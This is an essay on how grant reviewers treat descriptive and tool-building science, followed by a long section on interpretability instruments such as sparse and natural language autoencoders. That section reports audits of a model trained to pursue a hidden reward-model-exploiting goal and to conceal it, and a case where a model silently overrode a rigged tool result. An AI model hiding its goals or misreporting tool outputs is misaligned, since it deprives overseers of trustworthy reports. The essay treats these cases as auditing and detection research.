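Scientists who catalogue nature or build instruments often say that reviewers prefer research that tests a hypothesis, so rejections like those Francisco Mojica received for his CRISPR paper are typical. If these scientists are right, tools and surveys need protected funding like the BRAIN Initiative's. But most of the best-cited papers in science describe methods, which suggests that scientists already value tools highly.

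### How reviewers came to expect a hypothesis

NIH sends each grant application to a panel of outside scientists called a study section. Under federal rules, the panel judges five things: the project's significance, its innovation, its approach, the investigators, and their working environment. The rules don't require a hypothesis. That expectation came from reviewers and from the advice that institutions gave applicants. Boston University's 1999 guide to grant writing warned that most reviewers thought a good application needed a strong hypothesis. In early 2009, *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, a web page from NIH's infectious-disease institute, NIAID, listed "Yes" as the answer to whether an application should be hypothesis-driven. According to Case Western Reserve University, NIH's guidelines for its main grant, the R01, also said that a strong application starts from a "strong,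 solid hypothesis".

NIH's application form is more permissive. Applicants have to list their objectives, and NIH gives six examples, including testing a hypothesis and developing new technology. NIH has used this wording since at least 2010. *One Medicine One Science* reports that in 2014 Matthew Fenton, a senior NIAID official, said NIH had historically promoted hypothesis-driven science but was slowly changing, and now welcomed both descriptive and technology-driven proposals.

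NIAID's advice to applicants has hardly changed, though. Its *Draft Specific Aims* says an application needs a hypothesis because "that's what reviewers expect". Its example of a weak objective is measuring the level of some substance in 1,000 samples to see what the pattern looks like. NIAID says such a result is rarely significant in itself and should usually be part of the preliminary data, which applicants collect before they apply. This advice leaves open who pays to collect those data. NINDS, NIH's neurology institute, is less strict. Its *Writing Specific Aims* tells applicants to state their hypothesis "if relevant".

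### What "descriptive" means as a criticism

In *Descriptive Science*, the microbiologists Casadevall and Fang (2008) explain how reviewers use the word "descriptive". Descriptive research collects information without a particular question in mind, while hypothesis-driven research tests a specific explanation. A ruder name for descriptive research is a "fishing expedition", since the researcher casts a net without knowing what it will catch. Casadevall and Fang think reviewers who prefer hypotheses really want research that explains something or identifies a cause.

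They give the example of researchers who survey many cytokines, the signalling proteins of the immune system, during an infection, find that one increases, and infer that it matters. A reviewer would probably call this descriptive, since the increase might be a side effect. The reviewer will be satisfied if the researchers then show that blocking the cytokine has one effect and raising its level has the opposite effect. An interpretability researcher takes a similar step by following up a probe with a steering vector.

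Casadevall and Fang write that when a reviewer for their journal calls a paper "merely descriptive", the reviewer may mean that it found nothing new, that it suggested no interesting hypothesis, or that the researchers should have followed up a hypothesis with more experiments. More experiments would help in the last case but might waste money in the first. Casadevall and Fang therefore ask reviewers to say exactly what is missing.

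They defend description by pointing out that astronomy and palaeontology are almost entirely descriptive and that evolutionary theory depended on anatomy and taxonomy. But they also think reviewers can fairly ask more of a field once its scientists can do experiments, as microbiologists can. They accept that new instruments such as microarrays had returned parts of biology to an observational phase. So a field's age is a poor guide to whether it needs more description.

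Research on melanoma shows what such observation can add. Doctors treating this cancer with interleukin-2, an immune signal, had noticed that immune cells called T cells disappeared from the blood of patients whose tumours shrank, and they thought the cells had moved into the tumours. *In support of descriptive studies* (Marincola, 2007) reports that a survey of gene activity in the tumours found no sign of this. The survey suggested instead that the drug had activated a different part of the immune system, a possibility nobody had thought to test.

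The microbiologists Casadevall and Fang complain in *Mechanistic Science* (2009) that reviewers often use "mechanistic" and "descriptive" to mean good and bad. Neuroscientists have the same habit, although they disagree about what a mechanism is. Some mean interacting molecules and cells, and others include whole networks of brain regions. According to The Transmitter's *What are mechanisms?*, journals often require "mechanistic insights" without being able to define them, and reviewers disagree over whether a given paper has any. A map of connections between brain regions might seem mechanistic to one reviewer and descriptive to another.

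### Why funders favour hypotheses

The philosopher Chris Haufe (2013) argues in *Why do funding agencies favor hypothesis testing?* that funders favor hypothesis-driven research because it is relatively easy to judge. If an applicant wants to test a prediction of an established theory, reviewers can use the theory to see why the result matters and what would count as a test. They can then ask whether the proposed experiment is good enough. Reviewers have much less basis for judging a proposal to explore something unfamiliar, so they may not be able to tell a good explorer from a bad one by reading it.

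Exploratory research is harder to fund partly because reviewers often want a power calculation, which shows how many samples a study needs to detect an effect of a certain size. The applicant has to name an effect and guess its size, and someone doing exploratory work may be unable to do either. Kern (2013) argues that too much emphasis on these calculations and on fixed study designs damages exploratory research, and that funders should move money towards rapid exploration.

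Haufe's explanation applies better to surveys than to instruments. A team improving a calcium indicator, for example, has a measurable target and needs no hypothesis about the brain, so reviewers can judge its project at least as easily as a hypothesis test. If reviewers favour projects that are easy to judge, we would expect them to be fairly kind to tools with a measurable target and hard on open-ended surveys and instruments whose use nobody can yet foresee.

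Haufe had earlier studied guidance from major US and British funders with the philosophers Maureen O'Malley, Kevin Elliott and Richard Burian. Their paper, *Philosophies of funding* (O'Malley, Elliott and colleagues, 2009), concludes that successful science includes more kinds of research than the guidance emphasised. NIH had a grant for exploratory projects, the R21, but it was meant for the early stages of a project. O'Malley and colleagues worried that this would make it harder for researchers to return to exploring later, when an experiment had turned up something unexpected.

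Both studies mostly examined what funders tell applicants and reviewers, but the money can be used quite differently. In the late 1990s, the neuroscientist Pedro Maldonado won a grant from a Chilean national programme that openly favoured hypothesis testing. He proposed to test whether the brain uses the precise timing of neurons' activity to separate a scene into objects. Much of the money paid for a laboratory set-up for recording from animals' neurons while the animals look freely at pictures, and that set-up works whether or not the hypothesis is true.

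### What NIH asks reviewers now

Since January 2025, NIH panels have judged most research projects under a simpler system, designed to assess whether a project should be done and whether it can be done (NIH, 2023). Reviewers give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for its rigour and feasibility. They no longer score the investigators and their institution, and say only whether the expertise and resources are sufficient.

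The criteria in NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* don't mention hypotheses. Under importance, reviewers ask whether the project addresses a gap in knowledge, solves a critical problem or creates a "conceptual or technical advance". A new microscope could count as a technical advance, and a survey could address a gap in knowledge. Under rigour, reviewers consider controls, bias and whether the sample is large enough, so exploratory researchers who can't name an expected effect may still have trouble.

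NIH made the change because reviewers found the old system complicated and because the agency worried that famous applicants had an unfair advantage. It wasn't trying to help exploratory research, and the same reviewers still sit on the panels with whatever preferences they had before.

Other recent changes could matter as much. NIH review panels used to discuss about half of the applications they received. Most will now discuss only 30–35%, because NIH has more than 35,000 applications to review for its January 2027 round (NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026)). NIH will still consider the middle third for funding, but a panel member who likes an unusual project in that group will have no chance to defend it in discussion. NIH has also proposed to stop releasing overall scores, even to its own staff, and to put applications into three broad categories instead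 (NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026)). Staff would then have more freedom to choose among good applications, which they could use to protect tool-building or to support other work that the agency's leaders prefer.

### Has the preference cost anyone money?

Much of the evidence that reviewers penalize descriptive work comes from scientists' personal accounts. Fischman writes in *The 'Descriptive' Curse* that anyone who has served on a grant panel knows the remark that a project is sound but "too descriptive", and knows it is fatal. In *Would Harvey, Sulston, and Darwin Get Funded Today?*, Rajan recalls hearing a colleague on an NIH panel dismiss a proposal as "descriptive". Rajan objects that the word would also apply to William Harvey's account of blood circulation and to John Sulston's record of how every cell in the worm *C. elegans*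 arises.

These critics know how review panels talk, but they can't say how often a good proposal fails only because it is descriptive. Most applications fail, and a reviewer who finds a project dull may call it descriptive out of politeness. Measuring the effect would require classifying many funded and unfunded applications, then comparing the scores of descriptive and hypothesis-driven ones of similar quality. None of these critics reports such a comparison.

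The most closely related experiment is about novelty. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) had 142 researchers at a medical school each score 15 research proposals, and proposals that combined topics in unusual ways got lower scores. This doesn't show that reviewers penalize descriptive work, because a new hypothesis can combine topics in unusual ways just as easily as a survey can.

The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don't Predict Success* describes two studies of whether NIH scores predict results. One, of more than 130,000 projects, found that those with better scores produced more papers, citations and patents. Ferric Fang, who also wrote about descriptive science, looked with colleagues only at projects with good scores. They found that many with the weaker scores in that group did very well and some with the best scores did badly. Both studies could follow only funded projects, so they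 couldn't show whether panels had wrongly rejected surveys.

Journals have left a clearer record. In 2008 *Infection and Immunity*, where Casadevall and Fang were writing, stated in its instructions that it would not consider purely descriptive papers. Some other journals had a policy of rejecting surveys of gene activity. Such rules probably affect funding indirectly, because a researcher who can't publish a survey will find it harder to win the next grant.

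The preference also affects how scientists describe their work. Fazio, Khediri and James (2026), in *The hypothesis becomes forced*, interviewed 16 postdoctoral researchers in materials science and chemistry. Most saw hypothesis testing as a mark of good science, but some found it impractical in their own projects and had to explain the mismatch to themselves or present their work differently. The sample is too small and narrow to show how common this is, but the finding fits a complaint in *Hypothesis-Limited Research* that papers and grant proposals put the hypothesis first when it usually grew out of earlier data.

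If applicants routinely present exploration as hypothesis testing, reviewers' preference for hypotheses does less damage to research than its critics fear, because the exploration still gets done. The preference may be worse for newcomers, who haven't yet learned to present their work this way. NIH has also funded large-scale description, including much of the human genome sequence, ENCODE and surveys of the brain's cell types, largely through special programmes. Such large surveys cost far more than an ordinary grant, so they would have needed special arrangements even if every reviewer had favoured description. Supporters of these programmes may argue that ordinary review would never have funded the work, but the use of special programmes doesn't show that.

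### The most-cited papers

Grant reviewers judge research before it is done, whereas citations reflect how other scientists used it afterwards. Papers about methods are cited extremely often. *The top 100 papers* (Van Noorden, Maher and Nuzzo, *Nature*, 2014) listed the most-cited papers of all time, and the great majority described a laboratory method or a piece of software. In 2025 *Nature* published a similar list for the twenty-first century. Its figures are ranges because it draws on five databases that count citations differently.

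| What the paper provided | Year | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| *From the 2014 list* | | |
| A way to measure the protein in a solution | 1951 | 305,000 |
| A way to separate proteins by size in a gel | 1970 | 213,000 |
| A faster way to measure protein, using a dye | 1976 | 156,000 |
| A way to sequence DNA | 1977 | 65,000 |
| *From the 2025 list* | | |
| A design for training very deep neural networks | 2016 | 104,000–254,000 |
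| A formula for comparing gene activity | 2001 | 150,000–185,000 |
| A guide to finding themes in interviews | 2006 | 100,000–230,000 |

The 1951 paper, by the biochemist Oliver Lowry and colleagues, was still first on an updated all-time citation list that *Nature* also published in 2025. Lowry didn't think it was a great paper. Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix had about 5,000 citations in 2014, when a paper needed more than 12,000 to reach the top 100.

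The 2001 formula shows how a modest piece of work can collect so many. Because PCR roughly doubles the DNA in each cycle, a sample that starts with more copies becomes detectable sooner. Suppose a gene in treated cells reaches the detection level three cycles earlier than in untreated cells, after a correction for the total amount of material. The treated cells then started with

2³ = 8

times as many copies. Kenneth Livak had put the formula in a manual for laboratory equipment, and Thomas Schmittgen wanted something he could cite in a paper. The two published it together, and anyone who does this very common calculation can now cite them.

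Descriptive papers are also cited more than their reputation suggests. Two of the ten most-cited papers of this century report how many people get cancer and die of it in each country. They test no hypothesis, but almost anyone who writes about a cancer needs the figures to introduce the topic.

### Why methods collect citations

Scientists cite a method every time they use it so that readers can repeat the experiment, but they don't always cite the discoveries they rely on. A very successful discovery may stop gathering citations because scientists assume that readers already know about it, as biologists do when they mention the double helix.

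The number of possible users matters too. If 1% of a million papers a year used a protein test and cited the paper that introduced it, that paper would gain 10,000 citations a year. A paper reporting a discovery that transforms a field with 2,000 papers a year would gain 1,000 if half of them cited it. The difference reflects how many people needed each paper, but doesn't measure how much they learned from it.

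In *Characterizing highly cited method and non-method papers using citation contexts*, Henry Small (2018) distinguished method papers from other papers by the sentences in which scientists cite them. In a large collection of biomedical papers, sentences that cited a method tended to contain words like "using" and to come from the methods section, and they had fewer cautious words such as "may". This makes sense, because scientists citing a method are mostly reporting what they did in the laboratory, so they have less reason to hedge than when they repeat a finding that could be wrong.

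Small's result shows that citation counts combine two different things. If 100,000 papers cite a protein test, scientists found it useful and trusted it. If 5,000 cite a theory, some of those citations may come from scientists who disagree with it. Neither number measures insight, and comparing them is not very meaningful.

Citations are an incomplete record of how much a tool is used. CRISPR gene editing is among the most widely adopted tools of the century, but none of the papers that introduced it reached the top of *Nature*'s 2025 list. Several groups published important steps, so users divide their citations among many papers, and some probably cite only a later protocol.

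### The tools that nobody adopted

A list of the most-cited papers includes only tools that succeeded. Suppose scientists publish 1,000 papers on new methods, of which five receive 100,000 citations each and the rest receive ten each. They also publish 1,000 papers on discoveries, which receive 40 citations each. The five most-cited papers are all method papers, and the average method paper has about 510 citations, nearly 13 times as many as the average discovery paper. But 995 of the 1,000 scientists who published a method would have received more citations for a discovery.

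These numbers are invented, and nobody can work out the real ones from *Nature*'s lists. But the example shows why a scientist can't conclude from Lowry's success that building tools is a good way to earn citations. Papers from the BRAIN Initiative's grants for theories, models and methods give a more typical picture. After adjustment for topic and age, they had only slightly more citations than papers from ordinary grants.

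### Do new methods change a field's direction?

A field might cite a tool constantly without changing its direction, so other researchers have looked for a measure of that change. Leahey, Lee and Funk (2023), in *What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?*, used an index that depends on what later papers cite. For any paper, they divided later papers into those that cite it but none of its references (a), those that cite both (b), and those that cite only its references (c). The index is

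(a − b) / (a + b + c)

and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite it along with its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is then 0.4, and the paper counts as disruptive, because scientists who used it mostly stopped citing what came before.

Leahey and colleagues used essays that scientists had written about their own highly cited papers for Citation Classics, a series that ran from 1977 to 1993. From these essays, they identified whether each paper's novelty lay in a method, a theory or a result. New methods tended to be more disruptive and new theories less so, while new results made no consistent difference.

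This is better evidence than a citation count, because it compares methods with other contributions and looks at what happened to older work. But much of the pattern could come from scientists' habit of citing a method whenever they use it. A biologist who measures protein with Lowry's test cites Lowry and has no reason to cite the chemists Lowry relied on. This counts as a break with the past on the index, even if the biologist's ideas haven't changed. Scientists who propose a new theory usually have to argue with older theories, and people who discuss the new one cite both sides. The essays also come only from scientists whose papers were very successful, writing years later about the reasons for that success.

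In *Redefining the scientific method*, Alexander Krauss (2024) examined how scientists made about 750 major discoveries, including all those that had won a Nobel Prize in science. Of the discoveries made since 1900, 17% did not involve testing a hypothesis and 23% did not involve an experiment, but all required sophisticated methods or instruments, such as statistics, X-ray techniques or particle accelerators. Krauss concludes that science depends more on its instruments than on any fixed sequence of steps, and argues that new instruments triggered many of the major discoveries.

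A panel that insisted on a hypothesis would have rejected about 17% of the most important discoveries of the past century, if the researchers had described their work honestly. The rest did test a hypothesis, so it is reasonable for reviewers to favor proposals that have one. The 17% figure also doesn't show how many proposals without a hypothesis produced nothing useful.

The finding about instruments is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary research requires them too. If all major discoveries and 99% of forgettable studies used a sophisticated method, a funder could predict almost nothing about a study's chances of success from its use of one. The second figure may well be that high, since Krauss's definition is broad enough to include statistics. A better test would compare the number of discoveries made by laboratories that got a new instrument early with the number made by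 similar laboratories that got it late. Using an instrument is also different from building one, so a funder could accept everything Krauss found and still fund only question-driven projects that buy existing instruments.

### Early doubt and late reward

The evidence about grant review is consistent with the evidence about citations because review and citation happen at different times. A panel judges a tool before it has any users, when it may look like a gadget or a way to collect data without a hypothesis. Citations come only after other scientists have adopted it. A research system could therefore underfund new tools while its scientists heavily cite the few that succeed.

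The reward may also go to someone other than the person who did the early work. Douglas Prasher, who had sequenced the gene for green fluorescent protein, ran out of money and sent the gene to Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien. In 2008 they shared a Nobel Prize with Osamu Shimomura for the protein's discovery and development. By then Prasher was driving a courtesy van for a car dealer in Alabama. One career can't show that reviewers treat tool-builders worse, since plenty of people with good hypotheses lose their funding too. But it does show that citations can come too late to keep a laboratory open, as they did for Prasher's in 1992.

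Protected money therefore makes most sense for work at Prasher's stage, before a tool has users or a survey has produced anything to explain. The case is weaker for a tool that many laboratories already use, because they can request funding for it in their own grants, although somebody still has to pay for maintenance. It is also weaker for an instrument with a clear target, because an ordinary panel can judge it. Reviewers have some reason to be wary of earlier, less defined work, since most new tools may deserve to be ignored. Funders can't determine what share do from complaints about panels or lists of famous methods.

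## Sparse autoencoders: interpretability's own instrument programme

Interpretability researchers have run one large instrument programme of their own, to develop the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which learns a dictionary of features from a network's activity. Several groups invested heavily in it from 2023. At first they judged it mainly by how accurately it reproduced the network's activity, and broad tests on practical tasks came later.

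### Training a dictionary

An SAE's encoder chooses the strengths α of the dictionary items φ for an activity pattern h, and its decoder uses them to rebuild h. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. Apart from a constant, it is

|h − (α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …)|² + λ × (number of items in use)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty, as in Olshausen and Field's sparse coding. Here the penalty counts the items in use.

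Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activity (3.1, 3.9), and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions, at strengths 3.1 and 3.9, rebuild the pattern exactly. The third alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the penalty λ is 0.1 per direction used, the exact version has a loss of 0.2 and the one-direction version has a loss of 0.02 + 0.1 = 0.12, so training favours the single direction. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.02 and 0.03, and training favours the exact version.

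Researchers hoped that the single item would stand for one concept, such as a car, that the network had spread over both neurons. The formula has no term for concepts, so they had to assume that the network stores each concept as a direction and that only a few concepts are active at a time. If both assumptions hold, the shortest description of the activity may also be the meaningful one. Researchers could then list what a network represents without deciding beforehand what to look for.

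### Bigger dictionaries and a poor measure

After the first results on small language models in 2023, researchers scaled SAEs up to the largest models and found that the method still worked. Google DeepMind published a library of SAEs, Gemma Scope, for its open Gemma 2 models in 2024, and another for Gemma 3 in 2025, so other groups could use SAEs without paying to train their own. The website Neuronpedia supplies labels for many of the features, mostly written by language models.

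Researchers compared SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. Several new designs were better by this measure because they had lower error with the same number of latents. But nobody knew what a smaller error, short of zero, meant for someone using the tool. The DeepMind team later said that in its first six months of work it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation readable.

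In the two-neuron example, the version with no error lists the two neurons, which researchers had before they trained anything. Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data showed the same problem on a larger scale. The measure was still of some use, because larger dictionaries captured concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. But it couldn't show which concepts were still missing, or whether anyone needed them.

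### Losing to simple methods

The DeepMind team changed its mind about SAEs after trying them on tasks such as building probes. Probes built from SAE features mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team had expected them to do better because an ordinary probe can use any pattern in a network's activity, including accidental patterns in its training examples, while a probe limited to a few readable features is less likely to pick those up. Nguyen and colleagues found a partial exception in classifiers that detect personal information. SAEs seemed to do better there overall, but they did worse on English-only data.

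In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison on two Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts per task. They took the concepts from the labels of Google's public SAEs, so each concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. Methods that learn from labelled examples got up to 144 examples per concept.

In the detection task, a method had to recognise whether a text expressed the concept. Some texts used a related word in another sense, as a text about a river bank might do for the concept of banking. In the steering task, the method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

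3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

which falls to zero if any rating is zero. A fluent answer that ignored the concept therefore scored nothing.

Prompting the model to include the concept steered it best, and fine-tuning (further training on examples) came second. One of the best detectors was a simple calculation, the average activity on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection.

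Jørgensen and Hansen reply that poor labels had limited the SAEs' performance. They chose items using posts from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they kept the items that were most consistently active on posts with the tag and inactive on the rest, then tuned the steering strength for each item. These items steered a Gemma 2 model almost as well as a light form of fine-tuning did in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

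This is good evidence that the dictionaries contain better items than their labels suggested. But it gives up much of what made SAEs attractive, because a researcher who already has dozens of tagged posts about baseball could compute a steering vector directly from them, without an SAE.

SAEs also failed to beat a plain steering vector in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit. The DeepMind researchers say that a year earlier they would certainly have expected SAEs to help steer against a concept as abstract as awareness of being tested.

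### The hidden-goal audit

SAEs should be better suited to audits in which the auditors don't know what is wrong with the model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams to find it. Several teams did, some with help from interpretability tools.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers made this model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained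 the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal what it was doing. To win, an auditor must discover that the model knows about these biases and is exploiting them, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

Trenton Bricken and colleagues later gave the job to an AI agent. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but failed with one trained without them. So the first SAE may have worked mostly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents.

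Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an SAE trained only on general text, and it did not reliably help the agents. Their reports cited an SAE feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits. Agents that could search the text from the first stage of training often found the documents with an ordinary query such as "reward model". The SAE's failure here points to a serious weakness for safety work, because a real hidden goal may be just as rare in the text used to train an SAE.

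### Finding things nobody was looking for

SAEs have a better record when researchers don't start with a target. For example, two researchers found SAE features that indicate whether a language model knows anything about a person or thing. They didn't use refusals to find these features, but changing the features affected how readily the model said it didn't know. The DeepMind team finds this more convincing than a steering vector built to change refusals, because there are many ways to disrupt a model's answers.

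Planning is another example. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". By the end of that line, the model already represented possible rhymes such as "rabbit". They used a close relative of the SAE whose items can also serve as the parts of a circuit. Researchers can trace the circuit by estimating how much each item contributes to a particular output.

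Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of tracing on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model to solve a sum with a tool and rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The tracing showed items for "ends in 91" active while the model was still reading the question, and these outweighed an item for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model had evidently worked out the answer itself and relied on it. Researchers could have tested this explanation with a probe, but they would have had to think of the explanation first.

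The DeepMind team concluded that SAEs are a powerful tool for open-ended discovery, but that researchers with a clear target do better to collect examples of it. The team cut back its SAE research but still welcomed SAE work on tasks such as audits. Its conclusion is a fair reading of the tests up to 2025. However, the evidence that SAEs help with discovery consists of selected successes, and nobody has counted the searches that found nothing, so it is weaker than the evidence against SAEs on defined targets.

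Some researchers saw no reason to despair. Potts (2025), who had helped write *AxBench*, thought interpretability deserved serious long-term investment, although he wrote that August in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he still couldn't point to a success story for it in AI safety. He wanted researchers to study problems that matter instead of toy problems chosen to show how a method works. *Methodological disaster zone* compares interpretability with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training researchers also heard that supposed breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but they carried on and made progress.

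Researchers are also still working on repairing SAEs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an editing task in which researchers copy five items from one prompt to another to change which verb the model prefers. With standard SAEs on the small model GPT-2, the edit failed on all 512 prompts. With two modified versions, it worked on about 7% and 9% of them.

### Explanations in words

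In May 2026 Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences instead of dictionary items. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into text. The other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the average of

|h − (activation rebuilt from the text)|²

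as small as possible. To keep the text readable, researchers first train both copies on summaries in which another model guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a passage. They report the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions account for. It was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The NLA's training therefore also rewards reconstruction, but the paper that introduced it, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), tested it on a task. It repeated the hidden-goal audit without giving the agents any training data. Agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's text sometimes named the invented Oxford study, which its training text never mentioned, because the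 researchers had built the NLA from copies of the faulty model, which had learned about the study. The success rate was low, but it was a clear improvement over SAEs on this task.

Anthropic also used NLAs to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. In one case they mentioned it even before the word "vodka", the prompt's only plausible cue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples.

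The descriptions often contain invented details, such as quotations that aren't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several words and check them by other methods. In one check they took the description from the end of the couplet's first line, replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout, and steered the model with the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited descriptions. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. NLAs also need a lot of compute, because they write hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

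### Good reconstructions from false descriptions

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way and started another on deliberately false descriptions. By the end of training, the second reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, scoring 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Training also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, cutting its share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

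This may be partly because both NLAs usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA started only on descriptions of the passage's end scored 0.67. Anthropic's NLA for the much larger Opus 4.6 was more accurate, with about 64% of its claims about themes plausible, but only 24% of those about details. The experiment therefore shows that a good reconstruction score is no evidence that a description is true, though it doesn't show that every NLA is mostly wrong.

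Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies a book without summarising it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early natural language autoencoder by Slava Chalnev whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

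Researchers have proposed different fixes. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) changes the reward so that a description must fit the whole range of activations compatible with it. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training the network under study so that simple readouts can report chosen properties. These reports would be easier to check, but researchers would again have to choose the properties in advance.

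### Testing the newer tools sooner

Researchers began comparing NLAs with simple alternatives within months. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues collected odd things that language models do in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts when its two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". They then asked another AI model to predict whether changes like this would alter the behaviour. That model always saw the conversation, and in some trials it could also use SAEs, NLAs or activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations).

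None of the three tools improved the predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they changed the score for Gemma 3 by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is within chance variation. The tools' descriptions usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. These behaviours had causes that anyone could find by editing the prompt, so the result doesn't conflict with the hidden-goal audit, where the cause was planted during training.

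Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs help people think of explanations. They described four behaviours from the original NLA paper, including the answers in Russian, to older Claude models that could not have read the paper. In at least 60% of attempts, the model's first three guesses included the explanation found with the NLA. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the explanations, which may have made guessing easier. The result still weakens the case for using NLAs for open discovery, because asking a language model for guesses takes far less compute than training an NLA.

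Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests that resemble parts of an audit and ran them throughout training. In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B had to judge a writer's age or native language, or when a book was written. It was usually more accurate when given an NLA's descriptions of the model's activity than when given the text itself, so the descriptions contained information that the model had but could not easily report.

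Researchers therefore tested NLAs on tasks much sooner than SAEs, which had their first results in 2023 but no broad comparison with simple methods until 2025. Anthropic was already relying on NLAs for help with audits when it published the method, so use sometimes came before testing. But the early tests did expose the problem with reconstruction sooner. In Bazzani and Mossing's study, every test score rose sharply during the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. After that, the scores for dating books and for revealing how the model solved maths problems fell while reconstruction kept improving, so the reconstruction score alone would have given no reason to stop training.

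## Where neural networks differ from brains

Neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, so the record of neuroscience and biology may be a poor guide to interpretability. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages, some of which weaken the case for building instruments.

### Measurement is nearly free

Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network on millions of images, without noise, and return to the same neurons later. They can also read every weight, while a map of a brain's wiring shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. They can change any part of the network, too. In one experiment that Olah cites, a game-playing network could no longer detect one kind of enemy after researchers deleted a few features, but its other skills remained intact. In another, researchers rebuilt a large part of a network from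 scratch and inserted it into the network.

Researchers can also work backwards from a neuron to what it detects. They start with an image of random noise and adjust it step by step until the neuron responds strongly. If the result is a complete dog's head, the neuron detects more than an ear or a patch of fur, because each adjustment was made to increase its response. But researchers have to constrain the search to get recognisable pictures, and the constraints affect what the pictures show.

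One of the advantages Olah described has shrunk since 2021. Image networks apply the same weights at every position in an image, so the early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human cortex. People could study all 1,000, but large language models have millions of distinct neurons. The companies that make the leading models also don't release the weights, so outsiders can't record or edit anything inside them.

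Researchers can easily record a neural network's activity, which weakens the comparison between interpretability tools and biology's instruments. A Neuropixels probe records neurons that nobody could record before, so it provides new data even if researchers' theories of the brain are wrong. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) only rewrites activity that researchers have already recorded, so it is useful only if its assumptions about features are roughly right. The success of electrodes and sequencing machines is therefore weak evidence that SAEs will succeed. SAEs are more like data analysis methods, including those that failed when applied to a fully recorded microprocessor.

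Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability as reversing the usual order of science. Physicists look for mathematics to describe what they observe, while interpretability researchers start with a complete mathematical description of the network and run experiments to understand it. They are like a physicist who can see and move every atom but can't explain the weather. More recording won't help them much, so this difference favours starting from a question, though it leaves plenty of room for better methods of analysis.

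### Networks with known answers

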